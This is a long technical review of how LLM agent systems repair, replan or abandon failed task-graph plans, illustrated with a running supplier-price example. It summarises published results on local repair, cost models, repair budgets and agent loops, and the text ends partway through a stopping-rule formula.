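GraSP's planner makes repairs only within two arrows of the failed step and can change at most three steps and five arrows. Xia and colleagues argue that this region holds four or five steps however long the plan is, assuming about two arrows out of each step. The system can try to repair each step twice. After that, it may write one new plan, and if that also fails, a model picks actions one at a time.

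The supplier report doesn't fit that estimate well. Every subtask except S8, the email, is within two arrows of S4, counting arrows in either direction. The email may still need a new sentence if the table now mixes prices with and without tax.

In *Atomic Task Graph*, Zhang and colleagues use the record of how the planner split the work to choose the region to repair. Suppose the planner first wrote a single subtask, "get the three prices", and later split it into S2, S3 and S4. If B's and C's sites both fail, that original subtask is the smallest one that covers both failures. The system repairs that part of the plan and any affected subtasks downstream. The repaired part must take the same inputs as before and deliver a compatible output, so S6 would still receive three prices.

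A workflow can make the same repair before running the plan. A model first simulates the plan and looks for missing steps, unsuitable tools and bad dependencies. With Mistral-7B, this check flagged 18.9% to 27.4% of plans as risky, depending on the benchmark.

A system can also limit what the planner reads. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called *Task-Decoupled Planning*, in which the planner for a failing subtask receives that subtask's description, the results it depends on and the record of previous attempts at it, but not the history of other subtasks. In one example, an agent searching for flights finds no return flight from Peoria on the planned date. The planner looks for other transport within the same subtask, and the hotel search continues undisturbed.

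This works as long as the problem can be solved inside the subtask. But if the traveller has to visit a different city, the hotel search has to change too. Li and colleagues handle such cases with a separate revision step after each batch of subtasks, in which a model can rewrite, add or remove unfinished ones. The prompt requires the model to add new subtasks whenever none can start, and it has no option for giving up. After S4 fails, no subtask in the supplier report can start, so the model would have to add something even if C's price were unobtainable.

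Narrow contexts save tokens. On multi-step questions, Li and colleagues' system produced about 82% fewer output tokens than Plan-and-Act, which revises one overall plan. On simulated science experiments, it produced 70% to 75% fewer. It also scored higher on both. Its results against ReAct, which chooses one action at a time from the full history, were mixed. With GPT-4o, it answered 69% of the questions correctly to ReAct's 73%, but scored 53.2 on the experiments to ReAct's 50.6. On a travel-planning benchmark, it satisfied every constraint in at most one of 120 tasks. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of local replanning.

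Before running a repair, Dittany checks that the new subtasks would satisfy every requirement that remains unmet. It then looks at each unfinished subtask that would receive a new output. If the subtask can use that output as it is, Dittany only updates the arrow leading to it. Otherwise, it replaces the subtask and examines those that depend on it, so a small problem can lead to a large repair, but only where the dependencies require it.

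In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the user selects part of the graph and describes a change, and a model rewrites that part while its connections to the rest stay fixed. Thirteen people tried this alongside tools for merging and splitting subtasks. The extra tools reduced their effort, but they produced slightly better plans with the basic version, which offered manual edits and rewriting of the whole plan.

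### Do local repairs work?

GraSP recovered from 84.2% of failures caused by a missing requirement, compared with 61.8% when it replanned from scratch. For steps that ran but didn't have the intended effect, its recovery rate was about 16 percentage points higher than with full replanning.

The difference in final scores was much smaller. With DeepSeek V3.2, replacing local repair with a new plan after every failure lowered the score from 80.6 to 77.4 on ALFWorld and from 84.9 to 81.8 on ScienceWorld, the set of simulated science experiments. Across GraSP's benchmarks, 35% to 58% of runs succeeded without any repair, and the later fallbacks saved some of the runs that local repair couldn't fix.

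Part of this 3-point gap seems to reflect the harm done by repeated replanning. Another version of GraSP, which had no repair operators and went straight to the fallbacks after a failure, scored 78.6 and 82.9, better than replanning after every failure. Local repair itself added about 2 points.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect. With Mistral-7B, removing repair from their system lowered its score by 7.72 points on ALFWorld and 6.48 on ScienceWorld, while removing the simulation before execution lowered it by 4.87 and 3.99. The full system beat the best rival method on ALFWorld by 32 points, so repair accounts for about a quarter of that lead. They ran this test only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which probably make more mistakes that need repair, so a stronger planner may gain less. The experiment also didn't compare local repair with a full new plan.

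The largest test, Dittany's, covered 9,000 tasks in 30 open-source applications, all running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Sun and colleagues compared repairs within a subtask, such as retrying it or correcting its inputs, with edits to the graph. The token counts are partly estimates.

| Repairs allowed | Tasks passed | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 318 |
| Within a subtask only | 52.5% | 326 |
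| Graph edits only | 69.2% | 451 |
| Both | 84.8% | 375 |

On their own, repairs within a subtask did worse than no repair. Combined with graph edits, they raised the pass rate by almost 16 points and saved tokens, presumably because the system could fix small faults without adding subtasks. The best competing method, Reflexion, had a pass rate of 63.5%. It has a model write a critique of the failed attempt and try again.

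The gains varied widely across applications. Eight of the 30 applications accounted for about four fifths of the net gain, and each of them had passed at most a third of its tasks without repair. Some had one recurring fault. For instance, a stock-analysis application failed to meet a volatility requirement in 279 of its 300 tasks, and Dittany completed 276 of those. Four applications did slightly worse with Dittany. The system seems most useful when an application repeatedly leaves out something specific that a check can detect.

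The strongest evidence against small edits comes from a benchmark by He and colleagues. They took 200 sound plans, broke them in 1,150 ways, and gave GPT-4o an instruction that would undo each break. GPT-4o either rewrote the whole plan, rewrote a selected part without seeing the rest, or wrote a list of edits for software to apply. They also ran the revised plans for the math problems. The table shows how often the final answer was correct, excluding revisions the software couldn't apply.

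| Change needed | Whole plan | Selected part | List of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise an instruction | 86.0% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Change the agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Add a subtask | 86.0% | 12.8% | 26.8% |
| Merge subtasks in sequence | 86.0% | 85.7% | 37.0% |
| Merge parallel subtasks | 76.0% | 2.0% | 16.7% |
| All changes | 84.0% | 54.5% | 55.3% |

The software couldn't apply 53 of the 250 lists of edits. Counting those as wrong lowers the last figure from 55.3% to 43.6%. He and colleagues point out that each edit depends on the state of the plan after the previous one, so an early mistake carries forward. Edits in Kaer's planner also depend on earlier ones, because inserting or pruning a subtask renumbers all the later subtasks.

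Small edits worked well when only one subtask had to change, but badly when a new subtask had to fit among existing ones, partly because the model lacked context. When GPT-4o rewrote only a selected part of the plan, its accuracy at adding a subtask rose from 12.8% to 37.8% if it could also read the full plan. Rewriting the whole plan left at least 97% of the other subtasks unchanged for every kind of change.

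GraSP's insertions probably did better because its graph lists what each step requires. Opening a microwave, for example, meets a missing requirement without changing the heating step's input. He and colleagues' plans were also revised before execution, so they had no completed work to lose, which removes one of the main reasons to prefer a local repair. For S4, these results favour a new instruction over an inserted subtask where both would work. They also suggest showing the planner the whole graph even when it may edit only part of it.

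### When the arrows are wrong

Checks for loops and missing inputs don't verify that the planner drew the right arrows. If the planner had omitted the arrow from S5 to S6, the graph would pass both checks, but S6 would have no exchange rate.

*Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested whether a model can correct such arrows. Minecraft players gather materials and turn them into other items, so each item has arrows from the items it requires. A model with 7 billion parameters drew this graph from memory. It left out some requirements, added unnecessary ones and included items that don't exist in the game. Accuracy was the share of 67 target items with exactly the right arrows leading into them.

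Asking the model to correct its graph after failures barely helped. The model often repeated the same error, and accuracy levelled off at around 0.4, the same as for an agent that never corrected the graph. Lee and colleagues' system, XENON, used ordinary code to make the corrections. Its accuracy reached about 0.6 in one version of the game and about 0.9 in another, where the software that carries out the actions was more capable.

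XENON first has to decide whether an item is out of reach because of a wrong action or a wrong arrow:

1. For each item, it counts how often mining, crafting and smelting have succeeded and failed. It rules out an action once failures outnumber successes by two.
2. If it has ruled out all three actions, it blames the arrows.
3. It replaces the item's requirements with those of similarly named items that the agent has already obtained, and asks for larger quantities at each revision.
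4. After more than three revisions, it suspects that the item doesn't exist and stops requiring it for anything else.

Whenever the agent obtains an item, the materials it actually used replace the guess.

In a text version of the game where actions never failed by accident, XENON reached an accuracy of 0.97. Accuracy was 0.57 when the model corrected the arrows instead, and 0.53 when nothing corrected them. Lee and colleagues then changed the game's rules to contradict what the model had learned in training. XENON stayed at 0.97, while accuracy fell to 0.30 with the model's corrections and 0.13 with none. The model's corrections helped more under the changed rules, but most of the arrows were still wrong.

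A larger model might correct itself better than this one did. XENON also learned from hundreds of attempts in a world with fixed rules, whereas a planner facing a single failed supplier report has no record of past attempts to learn from. A company that runs the same report every week could build that record and use it to find inputs that the successful runs needed but the graph left out.

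## Choosing between repair, full replanning and giving up

Repair may not be the best response even when a valid edit exists for S4. If a public catalogue lists C's price, a new instruction for S4 is quick to write, keeps the four completed outputs, and leaves the user with almost the same plan. But a patched plan can be worse than a new one if, for example, the catalogue lists all three suppliers and treats tax the same way for each. A new plan would take every price from the catalogue, while a repair that keeps the prices from A's and B's own sites would mix sources that may treat tax differently. If nobody can supply C's price, further repairs and new plans both waste effort, and the system should tell the user early that the price is unavailable.

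### Is it easier to change a plan than to write one?

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that changing a plan is not guaranteed to take less work. They compared two yes-or-no questions about STRIPS-style planning problems:

- Planning: does any plan reach the goal?
- Modification: does any plan solve the new problem and keep at least k steps of the old plan?

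When k is 0, the two questions are the same, so modification can't be easier in general. It isn't harder in general either, because both problems are PSPACE-complete. Most computer scientists expect that no algorithm can solve such problems quickly in every case.

Nebel and Koehler proved that for some restricted kinds of planning, a fast algorithm can find a new plan, but modifying an old one is NP-complete and so probably has no fast algorithm. This can happen even when the old and new problems start from the same state and their goals differ by a single condition. Modification is harder because the planner must work out which combination of old steps it can keep, as well as find a plan that works. They also proved that when planning itself is hard, modification is still hard in the worst case, even if the planner may keep as little of the old plan as it likes.

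Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared the two approaches on actual planning problems. Their repair method adapted the old plan to the new situation, and the alternative planned from scratch. Repair kept more of the old plan and could also produce a plan more efficiently. They measured stability by the distance between the plans:

distance = (actions only in the old plan) + (actions only in the new plan)

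If a catalogue lookup replaces S4 and nothing else changes, the distance is 2. Tewari reports that in one set of problems from that study, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, compared with 66.0% for replanning. Repair's advantage grew with problem size.

These findings are consistent with the proofs, which concern the worst case and so allow savings on ordinary problems. Fox and colleagues' repair method also didn't have to keep as many of the original steps as possible, so it avoided the search that makes strict modification hard.

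A test by Talamadupula and colleagues gives an idea of how long that search takes. They generated 48 warehouse problems in which packages fell off vehicles or vehicles broke down. The same planner either started afresh or was penalized for each action it dropped from the old plan. Starting afresh was faster by orders of magnitude. The planner reused none of its earlier search in either case, so the old plan only added a constraint.

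### Three definitions of repair

Whether a broken plan counts as repairable depends on what the repair is allowed to change. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) studies three repair algorithms for hierarchical planning, in which a planner uses stored methods to break each task into smaller ones until it reaches single actions.

- IPyHOPPER replans the smallest task that contains the failed action, then simulates the rest of the plan. If no version of that task works, it moves up to a larger one.
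- SHOPFixer also replaces part of the hierarchy, but it records which steps rely on which conditions. It can therefore find a later step that is going to fail and jump straight to the part of the plan responsible.
- REWRITE plans from scratch, but the new plan must begin with exactly the actions that have already run. It makes no attempt to keep the rest, so it is close to full replanning.

In one case, a satellite's camera lost its calibration just before it was due to take a picture. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer added a second calibration to the plan. REWRITE couldn't, because its whole plan, including the actions already taken, had to follow the stored methods, which always put an observation between two calibrations.

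Zaidins and colleagues proved that IPyHOPPER can in principle make every repair that SHOPFixer can. REWRITE can make some repairs that the other two can't, but it misses some that both can make.

They then disrupted plans for 70 problems, 50 times each, and gave the algorithms 300 seconds per repair. The problems involved satellites, planetary rovers and factory orders. IPyHOPPER was generally fastest on the smaller problems, while SHOPFixer's records saved time on the larger ones. REWRITE was usually the slowest, but Zaidins and colleagues warn against reading much into its times because its inventors had not yet tried to make it efficient.

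The rover failures show why a failed repair isn't enough reason to give up. REWRITE failed 99 times and proved in 97 of those cases that no repair existed. SHOPFixer, working on the same disruptions under a looser definition, failed only 35 times, so it must have repaired at least 64 of the plans that REWRITE couldn't. IPyHOPPER failed 97 times, but 78 of those failures were timeouts, which prove nothing about whether a repair existed. (The success rates published for individual rover problems imply somewhat fewer failures, 75 for IPyHOPPER and 27 for SHOPFixer.)

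### Travel plans with cancelled flights and closed hotels

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of repair and full replanning with current language models. It takes itineraries that travellers have supposedly accepted, then makes a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. Each method receives the original request, the accepted itinerary, the disruption and the updated travel data.

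Of the 500 cases with one disruption, 375 still had a valid itinerary. In the other 125, the traveller required a hotel that was no longer available, so the right answer was to refuse. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all were solvable.

The three methods used the old itinerary in different ways:

- For full replanning, a language model made one call to turn the request into a list of requirements. Z3, an SMT solver, then looked for an itinerary that met them. It had no instruction to stay close to the old one.
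- For hierarchical repair, IPyHOPPER rebuilt the hierarchy behind the accepted itinerary and replaced the affected part. It used no language model.
- For local editing, a language model added, replaced or deleted items directly. It had two rounds of planning for one disruption, three for two and four for three. This method was an adaptation of an earlier system called iTIMO.

| Method | Model | Solvable single cases repaired | Unsolvable cases refused | All single cases | Compound cases |
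|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.0% | 100% | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Full replanning | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.1% | 68.0% | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| Full replanning | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 88.5% | 98.4% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Hierarchical repair | none | 95.7% | 100% | 96.8% | 89.0% |
| Local editing | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.7% | 100% | 87.8% | 67.0% |
| Local editing | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.8% | 100% | 88.6% | 75.5% |
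| Local editing | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 73.3% | 48.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

Full replanning with Gemini succeeded in 485 of 500 cases with a single disruption, and hierarchical repair succeeded in 484. In the 200 cases with compound disruptions, full replanning with Gemini succeeded in 186 and hierarchical repair in 178. Hierarchical repair reached its 300-second limit in 12 of the compound cases, so a longer limit might have closed the gap. Those timeouts also account for about 18 seconds of its 20-second average, while its median was 2.3 seconds.

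The methods differed much more in how much of the itinerary they changed. On single disruptions, a successful full replan made about 6.6 edits on average and kept 65% of the itinerary, while a successful hierarchical repair made one edit and kept 93%. On compound disruptions, full replanning made about 9 edits and hierarchical repair about 2.2. The difference on single disruptions was not due to the methods succeeding on different cases, since it was nearly the same on the 346 cases that both methods solved, where full replanning with Gemini made 6.8 edits and hierarchical repair made one.

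Since one edit was enough in those cases, most of the replanner's changes were unnecessary. A new plan can keep more of the old one. In He and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o could read the old plan as it wrote the new one, and it kept nearly all the other subtasks. Much of the instability in the travel study probably arose because nothing in the solver's setup favored keeping the old plan.

Counting correct refusals changed the ranking of some systems. With DeepSeek, full replanning repaired 338 solvable itineraries and local editing repaired 318. But local editing did better overall because it recognised all 125 unsolvable cases, while full replanning recognised 85. Every unsolvable case had the same kind of conflict, a missing required hotel, which is far easier to recognise than the absence of C's price from the entire web. The published results also don't separate wrongful refusals of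 solvable cases from other failures.

Local editing also used 19,000 to 24,000 tokens for a single disruption, while full replanning used about 900 to 1,400 because the solver did the planning. The supplier report has no formal model for a solver to use, so full replanning would not save as many tokens there.

Yuan and colleagues give several reasons not to attribute the results to repair or replanning alone. The methods also differed in the feedback they received, the options they could consider, their models and their budgets. The groups of compound cases used different itineraries that weren't matched for difficulty, so the study can't show that more disruptions make full replanning a better choice. All the disruptions were synthetic. Yuan and colleagues had to rerun 283 local-editing cases with DeepSeek after account-balance errors from the provider, and the raw records for local editing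 with Qwen are unavailable.

### Putting a price on change

The travel study doesn't establish how many successes are worth six extra edits. Tewari proposes a model that puts both on one scale. Let d be the depth of the damage, the share of the remaining plan that the failure affects. The three responses are worth

- repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ · δ_R(d) · n
- full replanning: V − c_P − σ · δ_P · n
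- giving up: W

V is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is. Repairing and replanning use resources c_R(d) and c_P. The remaining plan has n actions, and δ_R(d) and δ_P are the amounts of change per action under repair and replanning. Each changed action causes a loss σ to anyone who relied on the old plan, such as a user who approved it. W is the value of the alternative, such as handing the task to a person.

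Under the model's assumptions, repairing deeper damage takes more resources, produces a worse result and requires more changes, while replanning takes the same resources at any depth. Repair is therefore better for shallow damage, and there is at most one depth at which replanning becomes the better choice. If a new plan is worth less than W, the system should repair as long as repair is worth more than W, and otherwise give up.

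The paper uses n = 30, V = 40, c_P = 3, δ_P = 0.8, c_R(d) = 6d^1.2, Δ(d) = 8d^1.5 and δ_R(d) = 0.25d in its figures, with W = 30 in one of them. If a failure affects half of the remaining plan (d = 0.5), repair costs about 2.6, reduces quality by about 2.8 and changes 3.75 actions, while replanning costs 3 and changes 24 actions.

| Price per changed action | Repair | Full replanning | Giving up |
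|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.25 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 30.0 |

When changes are free, the system should write a new plan. At a price of 0.25, it should keep the old one, although the repaired plan is worse. The preference switches at the price where the extra cost of changing more actions equals the other advantages of a new plan:

σ\* = (Δ(d) + c_R(d) − c_P) / (n · (δ_P − δ_R(d)))

For this failure, σ\* is about 0.12. The same comparison at other depths gives the threshold for each price:

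| Price per changed action | Repair if the depth is below | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | Replan |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | Replan |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | Give up |

At a price of 0.4, a new plan is worth 27.4, less than the 30 for giving up. If giving up were worth 20 instead, the system should repair up to a depth of about 0.79 and replan beyond that. Once the price reaches about 0.67, repair is worth more than replanning at every depth, though giving up can still be worth more than both.

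In the supplier report, the model's answer depends on whether C's price is available elsewhere. S4's footprint is the whole remaining plan, so d = 1 and, unless changes are very expensive, the model recommends a new plan or giving up. With an equivalent price from a catalogue, only S4 itself is affected. The depth is then 0.25, which favours repair at every price in the table. (The average-footprint formula can estimate how much of a plan a typical failure affects, but it doesn't say whether a substitute exists.)

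Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI, and discloses that the firm may hold investments affected by the subject. However, readers can check the algebra themselves. Tewari also ran a separate program that tested the main threshold claims in 1.6 million evaluations and found no violations. This supports the mathematics but does not show whether the assumptions describe real agents.

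None of the model's parameters were fitted to data from agents. Tewari does compare the model with the travel study, where full replanning with Gemini led on compound disruptions, and counts that lead as a match for the switch the model predicts at greater depth. This is weak support, because the lead was eight cases, hierarchical repair had 12 timeouts, and the cases weren't matched for difficulty.

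A company would need its own numbers to use the model. It could take the costs of repair and replanning from its logs. The loss of quality is harder to measure, because the system would sometimes have to try both repair and replanning after the same failure and compare the results. The company would have to choose the price of change itself, and as the thresholds show, that choice can determine the outcome.

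### When to measure the damage

An orchestrator often has to choose before it has worked out how deep the damage goes. Finding out might mean checking the plan against the new situation, testing tools or searching for a substitute, all of which cost something. Tewari defines the value of a diagnosis as the improvement it would bring to the decision:

value = E[max(U_R(d), U_F)] − max(E[U_R(d)], U_F)

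U_R(d) is the value of repair at depth d, and U_F is the value of replanning or giving up, whichever is better. E is the average over the depths the system has not ruled out. The first term is the expected value if the system measures the depth before choosing, and the second is the expected value if it chooses without measuring.

Suppose changes carry no penalty and the depth is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. With the numbers above, repair is worth 39.4 in the shallow case and 27.9 in the deep one, and a new plan is worth 37 in both. Without a diagnosis, the system should replan, since repair averages only 33.6. A diagnosis lets it repair the shallow case and replan the deep one, which raises the average from 37 to 38.2. The system should therefore run the diagnosis only if the penalty for doing so is less than about 1.2.

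If the depth is instead 0.5 or 0.9, replanning is better in both cases, so a diagnosis has no value. It therefore makes sense to replan after every failure if the damage is reliably deep and replanning beats giving up. For S4, a quick search for a catalogue could be worthwhile because the result might change the decision. There is less reason to count the affected subtasks precisely when every plausible count leads to the same choice.

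### Does cheap planning leave any reason to keep a plan?

Language models can write a new plan in seconds. Tewari argues that once new plans take no effort to make, an agent should keep its old plan only if someone else is relying on it. In the model, setting both c_P and σ to zero makes a new plan effortless and the best available. A repair always takes some effort or loses some quality, so the threshold for repairing falls to zero. If others rely on the plan and the penalty for replacing it is 0.25, the system should still repair damage up to a depth of about 0.48.

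The paper makes an exception for small repairs that are free and lose no quality, which remain at least as good as a new plan. A bigger weakness in the claim is that the basic model assumes replanning finds the best plan available. In the travel study, full replanning with DeepSeek and Qwen solved about 85% of compound cases, fewer than hierarchical repair. In Xia and colleagues' tests of GraSP, replanning after every failure scored about 3 points below local repair. An agent may therefore have good reason to keep a plan that mostly works, even if nobody else has seen it. An appendix to Tewari's paper allows both repair and replanning to fail, which makes replanning less attractive when new plans are unreliable.

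Talamadupula and colleagues give two more reasons to keep a plan, which apply even when no one else relies on it. One is the work of checking a new plan when the planner has incomplete information about the world. A new plan for the supplier report might take seconds to write, but a person or program would still have to check that each new source lists the right product and treats tax the same way. Tewari's result still holds if c_P includes this work, but then writing plans faster won't be enough to bring c_P to zero.

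The other reason is a set-up cost that the agent has already paid, such as a subscription to a price database. This is less of a problem for the claim, because a planner with the subscription on record would probably use it in a new plan too, since using it again costs nothing. The old plan is worth protecting only if replanning would not otherwise take that payment into account.

The claim holds within the basic model, but it doesn't describe LLM agents whose new plans can fail and need checking. Others' reliance on a plan is still an important reason to keep it, but counting changed actions may be a poor way to protect that reliance. In the warehouse test, the method that kept the most old actions generally broke the most commitments between agents, such as a delivery that a packager was expecting. The few actions it changed could be the ones other agents relied on, and an unchanged action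 might no longer have the same result.

The user of the supplier report probably doesn't care which website S2 reads, but would care if the table switched from euros to dollars. A flat penalty per changed action counts both changes equally. It would be better to penalize changes to specific commitments, such as the currency, the recipient and the deadline, if the system has a record of them.

### Letting the agent choose

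Asking the model whether its plan is worth saving is simpler than calculating a threshold, and most LLM agents don't calculate one. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested this approach on 104 tasks on live websites, mainly with GPT-5-nano. After a failed attempt, the model received the history and decided whether the original plan was salvageable. If it said yes, it planned only the remaining steps; otherwise, it wrote a complete new plan. The model could replan once per task.

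Both the share of completed subgoals and overall task success rose substantially, but the new plans were less like those written by people. The share of human steps with an exact match fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL, a formal planning language. In the PDDL plans, the share of missing human steps also rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Some of that rise may come from the scoring, because a plan that continues from the last success leaves out steps the agent has already completed.

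Aghzal and colleagues don't report separate results for starting over and continuing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model chose well. A fairer test would compare its choices with a rule that always starts over and another that always continues. Some of the gain may also come from the second attempt alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little from its own round of replanning.

Many failures would have happened even with a better plan. When GPT-5-nano received plans written by people, it still completed only 36.4% of the tasks. It often failed because it repeated actions that had no effect or followed links that didn't exist. If the agent on S4 can't operate the catalogue's search box, the planner needs to give that agent another tool or assign S4 to another agent, whether it keeps the old plan or writes a new one.

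## Repair loops that do not end

A task graph contains no loops, but the process that repairs it is one. A subtask fails, the planner edits the graph, the orchestrator runs the edited part, and the next failure returns control to the planner. In the case of S4, this could go on indefinitely in four ways:

- The system repeats the same failed step. It opens C's login page, gets the same refusal and opens the page again.
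- The planner alternates between two plans. A catalogue price for C fails a check because it excludes tax, so the planner switches to the company's past orders. That price fails because it is a year old, so the planner goes back to the catalogue.
- The planner splits the subtask without limit. "Get C's price" becomes "log in" and "read the price", then "log in" becomes "find a password" and "enter it". However small the pieces get, one of them still needs a password that nobody has.
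- Each repair creates a new fault. The planner adds a subtask that puts tax on the catalogue price, but it uses the wrong country's rate. Another new subtask finds the right rate and returns it as 20 instead of 0.20, which makes the price with tax 21 times the price without it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three simple guards: a limit on steps, a check for repeated calls, and a check for whether the agent's state has stopped changing. The check for repeated calls detects an agent that keeps opening the login page and, if it covers enough past calls, the return to the catalogue. Splitting and faulty repairs can pass both checks because they produce new calls and a new graph each time, so only the step limit is sure to end all four loops.

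### What a repair budget guarantees

Suppose a plan starts with N subtasks, and the system allows at most B repairs, each of which adds at most L subtasks. Suppose also that each failure uses up one repair and that completed work never runs again. The plan can then contain at most N + BL subtasks, and each can complete only once. At most B + 1 executions can fail, because B failures lead to repairs and the next one ends the run. So

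executions ≤ N + BL + B + 1

For the supplier report, with B = 3 and L = 2, the bound is 8 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 18. (The true maximum is 17, because a run that ends in failure leaves at least one subtask uncompleted.)

The assumption about completed work fails if an output turns out to be wrong. If a check before S8 finds that A's price belongs to another product, S2, S6 and S7 all have to run again. In the worst case, every repair reopens the whole plan, and the bound becomes

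executions ≤ (B + 1)N + L · B(B + 1)/2

which is 44 in the example. The budget still ends the run, but S8 could run four times and send the user four emails.

Kaer never reruns completed subtasks, so its planner would have to insert three new ones to find the price, convert it and write the table. A limit of two new subtasks per repair would block that correction.

These bounds limit the number of executions, but a single execution can go on forever if the agent inside it keeps calling tools. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops without an effective limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. The most common kind, with 17 cases, was a retry with no cap. In one project, the planner keeps asking a model for a plan until the answer parses and passes a check, with no limit on attempts.

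A limit can also be in the wrong place. A cap on one agent's turns does not stop an outer loop that keeps calling that agent. The supplier report therefore needs separate limits on tool calls within S4 and on repairs to the plan.

None of these limits produces C's price. When the budget runs out, the user may still have no table, and the next repair might have worked. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, an agent that can't finish should explain what it completed and why it stopped, suggest what would help, and save its state so that the task can resume. For S4, that would mean delivering the prices of A and B and asking for a password.

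### How often agents loop

Hou and colleagues' count is low partly because they looked only for faults visible in code. Even in a program with sound limits, an agent can repeat steps without progress until it reaches the limit, and that shows up only in recorded runs.

MAST, a 2025 UC Berkeley taxonomy of multi-agent failures, has separate categories for repeating earlier steps and for not recognising when to stop. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that these account for 15.7% and 12.4% of failures, respectively. The difference matters for repair because an agent that doesn't recognise that it has finished needs a clearer stopping condition, not a new plan. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a software version of the same problem, in which a user of the AutoGen framework complained that ending one agent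 did not end the program.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, used a stricter definition, counting a loop whenever an agent repeated a tool call with the same arguments and received the same result. On CodeGym, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it could read its full history and in 57.3% when it had to work from summaries of older steps. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models working from summaries, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Harder tasks may cause both loops and failures, so the gap doesn't show how many runs would have succeeded without the loops.

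Other studies find that successful runs often contain repetition too. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports an average of 54.8 loops in failed runs of a coding agent and 25.3 in successful ones. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, failed runs averaged fewer loops than successful ones (6.4 against 9.9). *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. An agent may need to reopen a page or run the same test after a change, so a guard that stops every repetition would also stop useful work.

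Agents also tend to keep working after a run can no longer succeed. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), only 18% of failed coding runs ended soon after the error became unrecoverable.

Most of this evidence concerns repeated actions. None of these studies measures how often a planner alternates between two plans or keeps splitting a subtask.

### Remembering failures and changing the method

A planner is likely to propose a failed repair again if the attempt is missing from its history. Chen and colleagues took 300 points in recorded runs and removed the most recent tool call and its result from the history. Qwen3-8B then repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when both were left in.

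Keeping a record helped much less over a whole run. Agents whose summaries listed past actions still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs, about as often as those with ordinary summaries. Chen and colleagues also tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. In 71.3% of tasks, the model still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the blocker.

The orchestrator should therefore enforce the record of failed repairs itself. For S4, it could store the edit, the reason it failed and the conditions at the time. The conditions matter because fetching C's page again is pointless without a password but sensible once the user provides one. Checking only for exact repeats of the edit would still miss a reworded instruction that sends the agent to the same login page.

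An agent can have a perfect record of what failed and still not know what to try instead. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had later broken each loop. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and the number of steps fell by about two thirds, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

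Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, compared blocking a repeated action with handing control to a stronger model. Their agent normally used Jev, a fast model that scores the available actions without written reasoning. If Jev had already taken an action twice in the same observed state and proposed it again, their system, LoopRoute, gave an LLM control for up to two actions before Jev resumed.

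| Response to a loop | ALFWorld | MapReader (navigation) | TextWorld (cooking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Block the action and take Jev's next choice | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Block the action and ask Jev again | 82.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Let an LLM act (average of seven) | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |

When the LLMs controlled every step, they did about as well as LoopRoute on the first two benchmarks but cost much more. On cooking tasks, they averaged about 94% with full control, ten points more than LoopRoute. Some cooking actions can't be undone, so the LLM may take over after Jev has ruined the meal.

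A planner can escalate in a similar way by making a wider change after each failure. For S4, it could try a new instruction, then another agent, then an added subtask, then a new plan, and finally a question to the user. If it allows two attempts at each level and never goes back to an earlier one, S4 gets at most ten attempts. But an added subtask can also fail and start its own series of attempts, so the whole run still needs a budget.

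Since some repetition is useful, escalation needs a reliable trigger. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) uses a rule to flag a possible loop in a coding agent's work, then asks a model whether the agent is stuck, with instructions to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress, such as a new kind of error. These instructions make sense for retries, but they could lead the model to miss a series of faulty repairs, because each one produces a new error.

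### When another repair is likely to do harm

A repair can break a plan that was already correct, especially if a faulty check triggered it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, turn this risk into a stopping rule. Let b be the probability that the current plan is correct, α the probability that a repair fixes an incorrect plan, and β the probability that it breaks a correct one. One more repair changes the probability of a correct plan by

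gain = (1 − b)α − bβ

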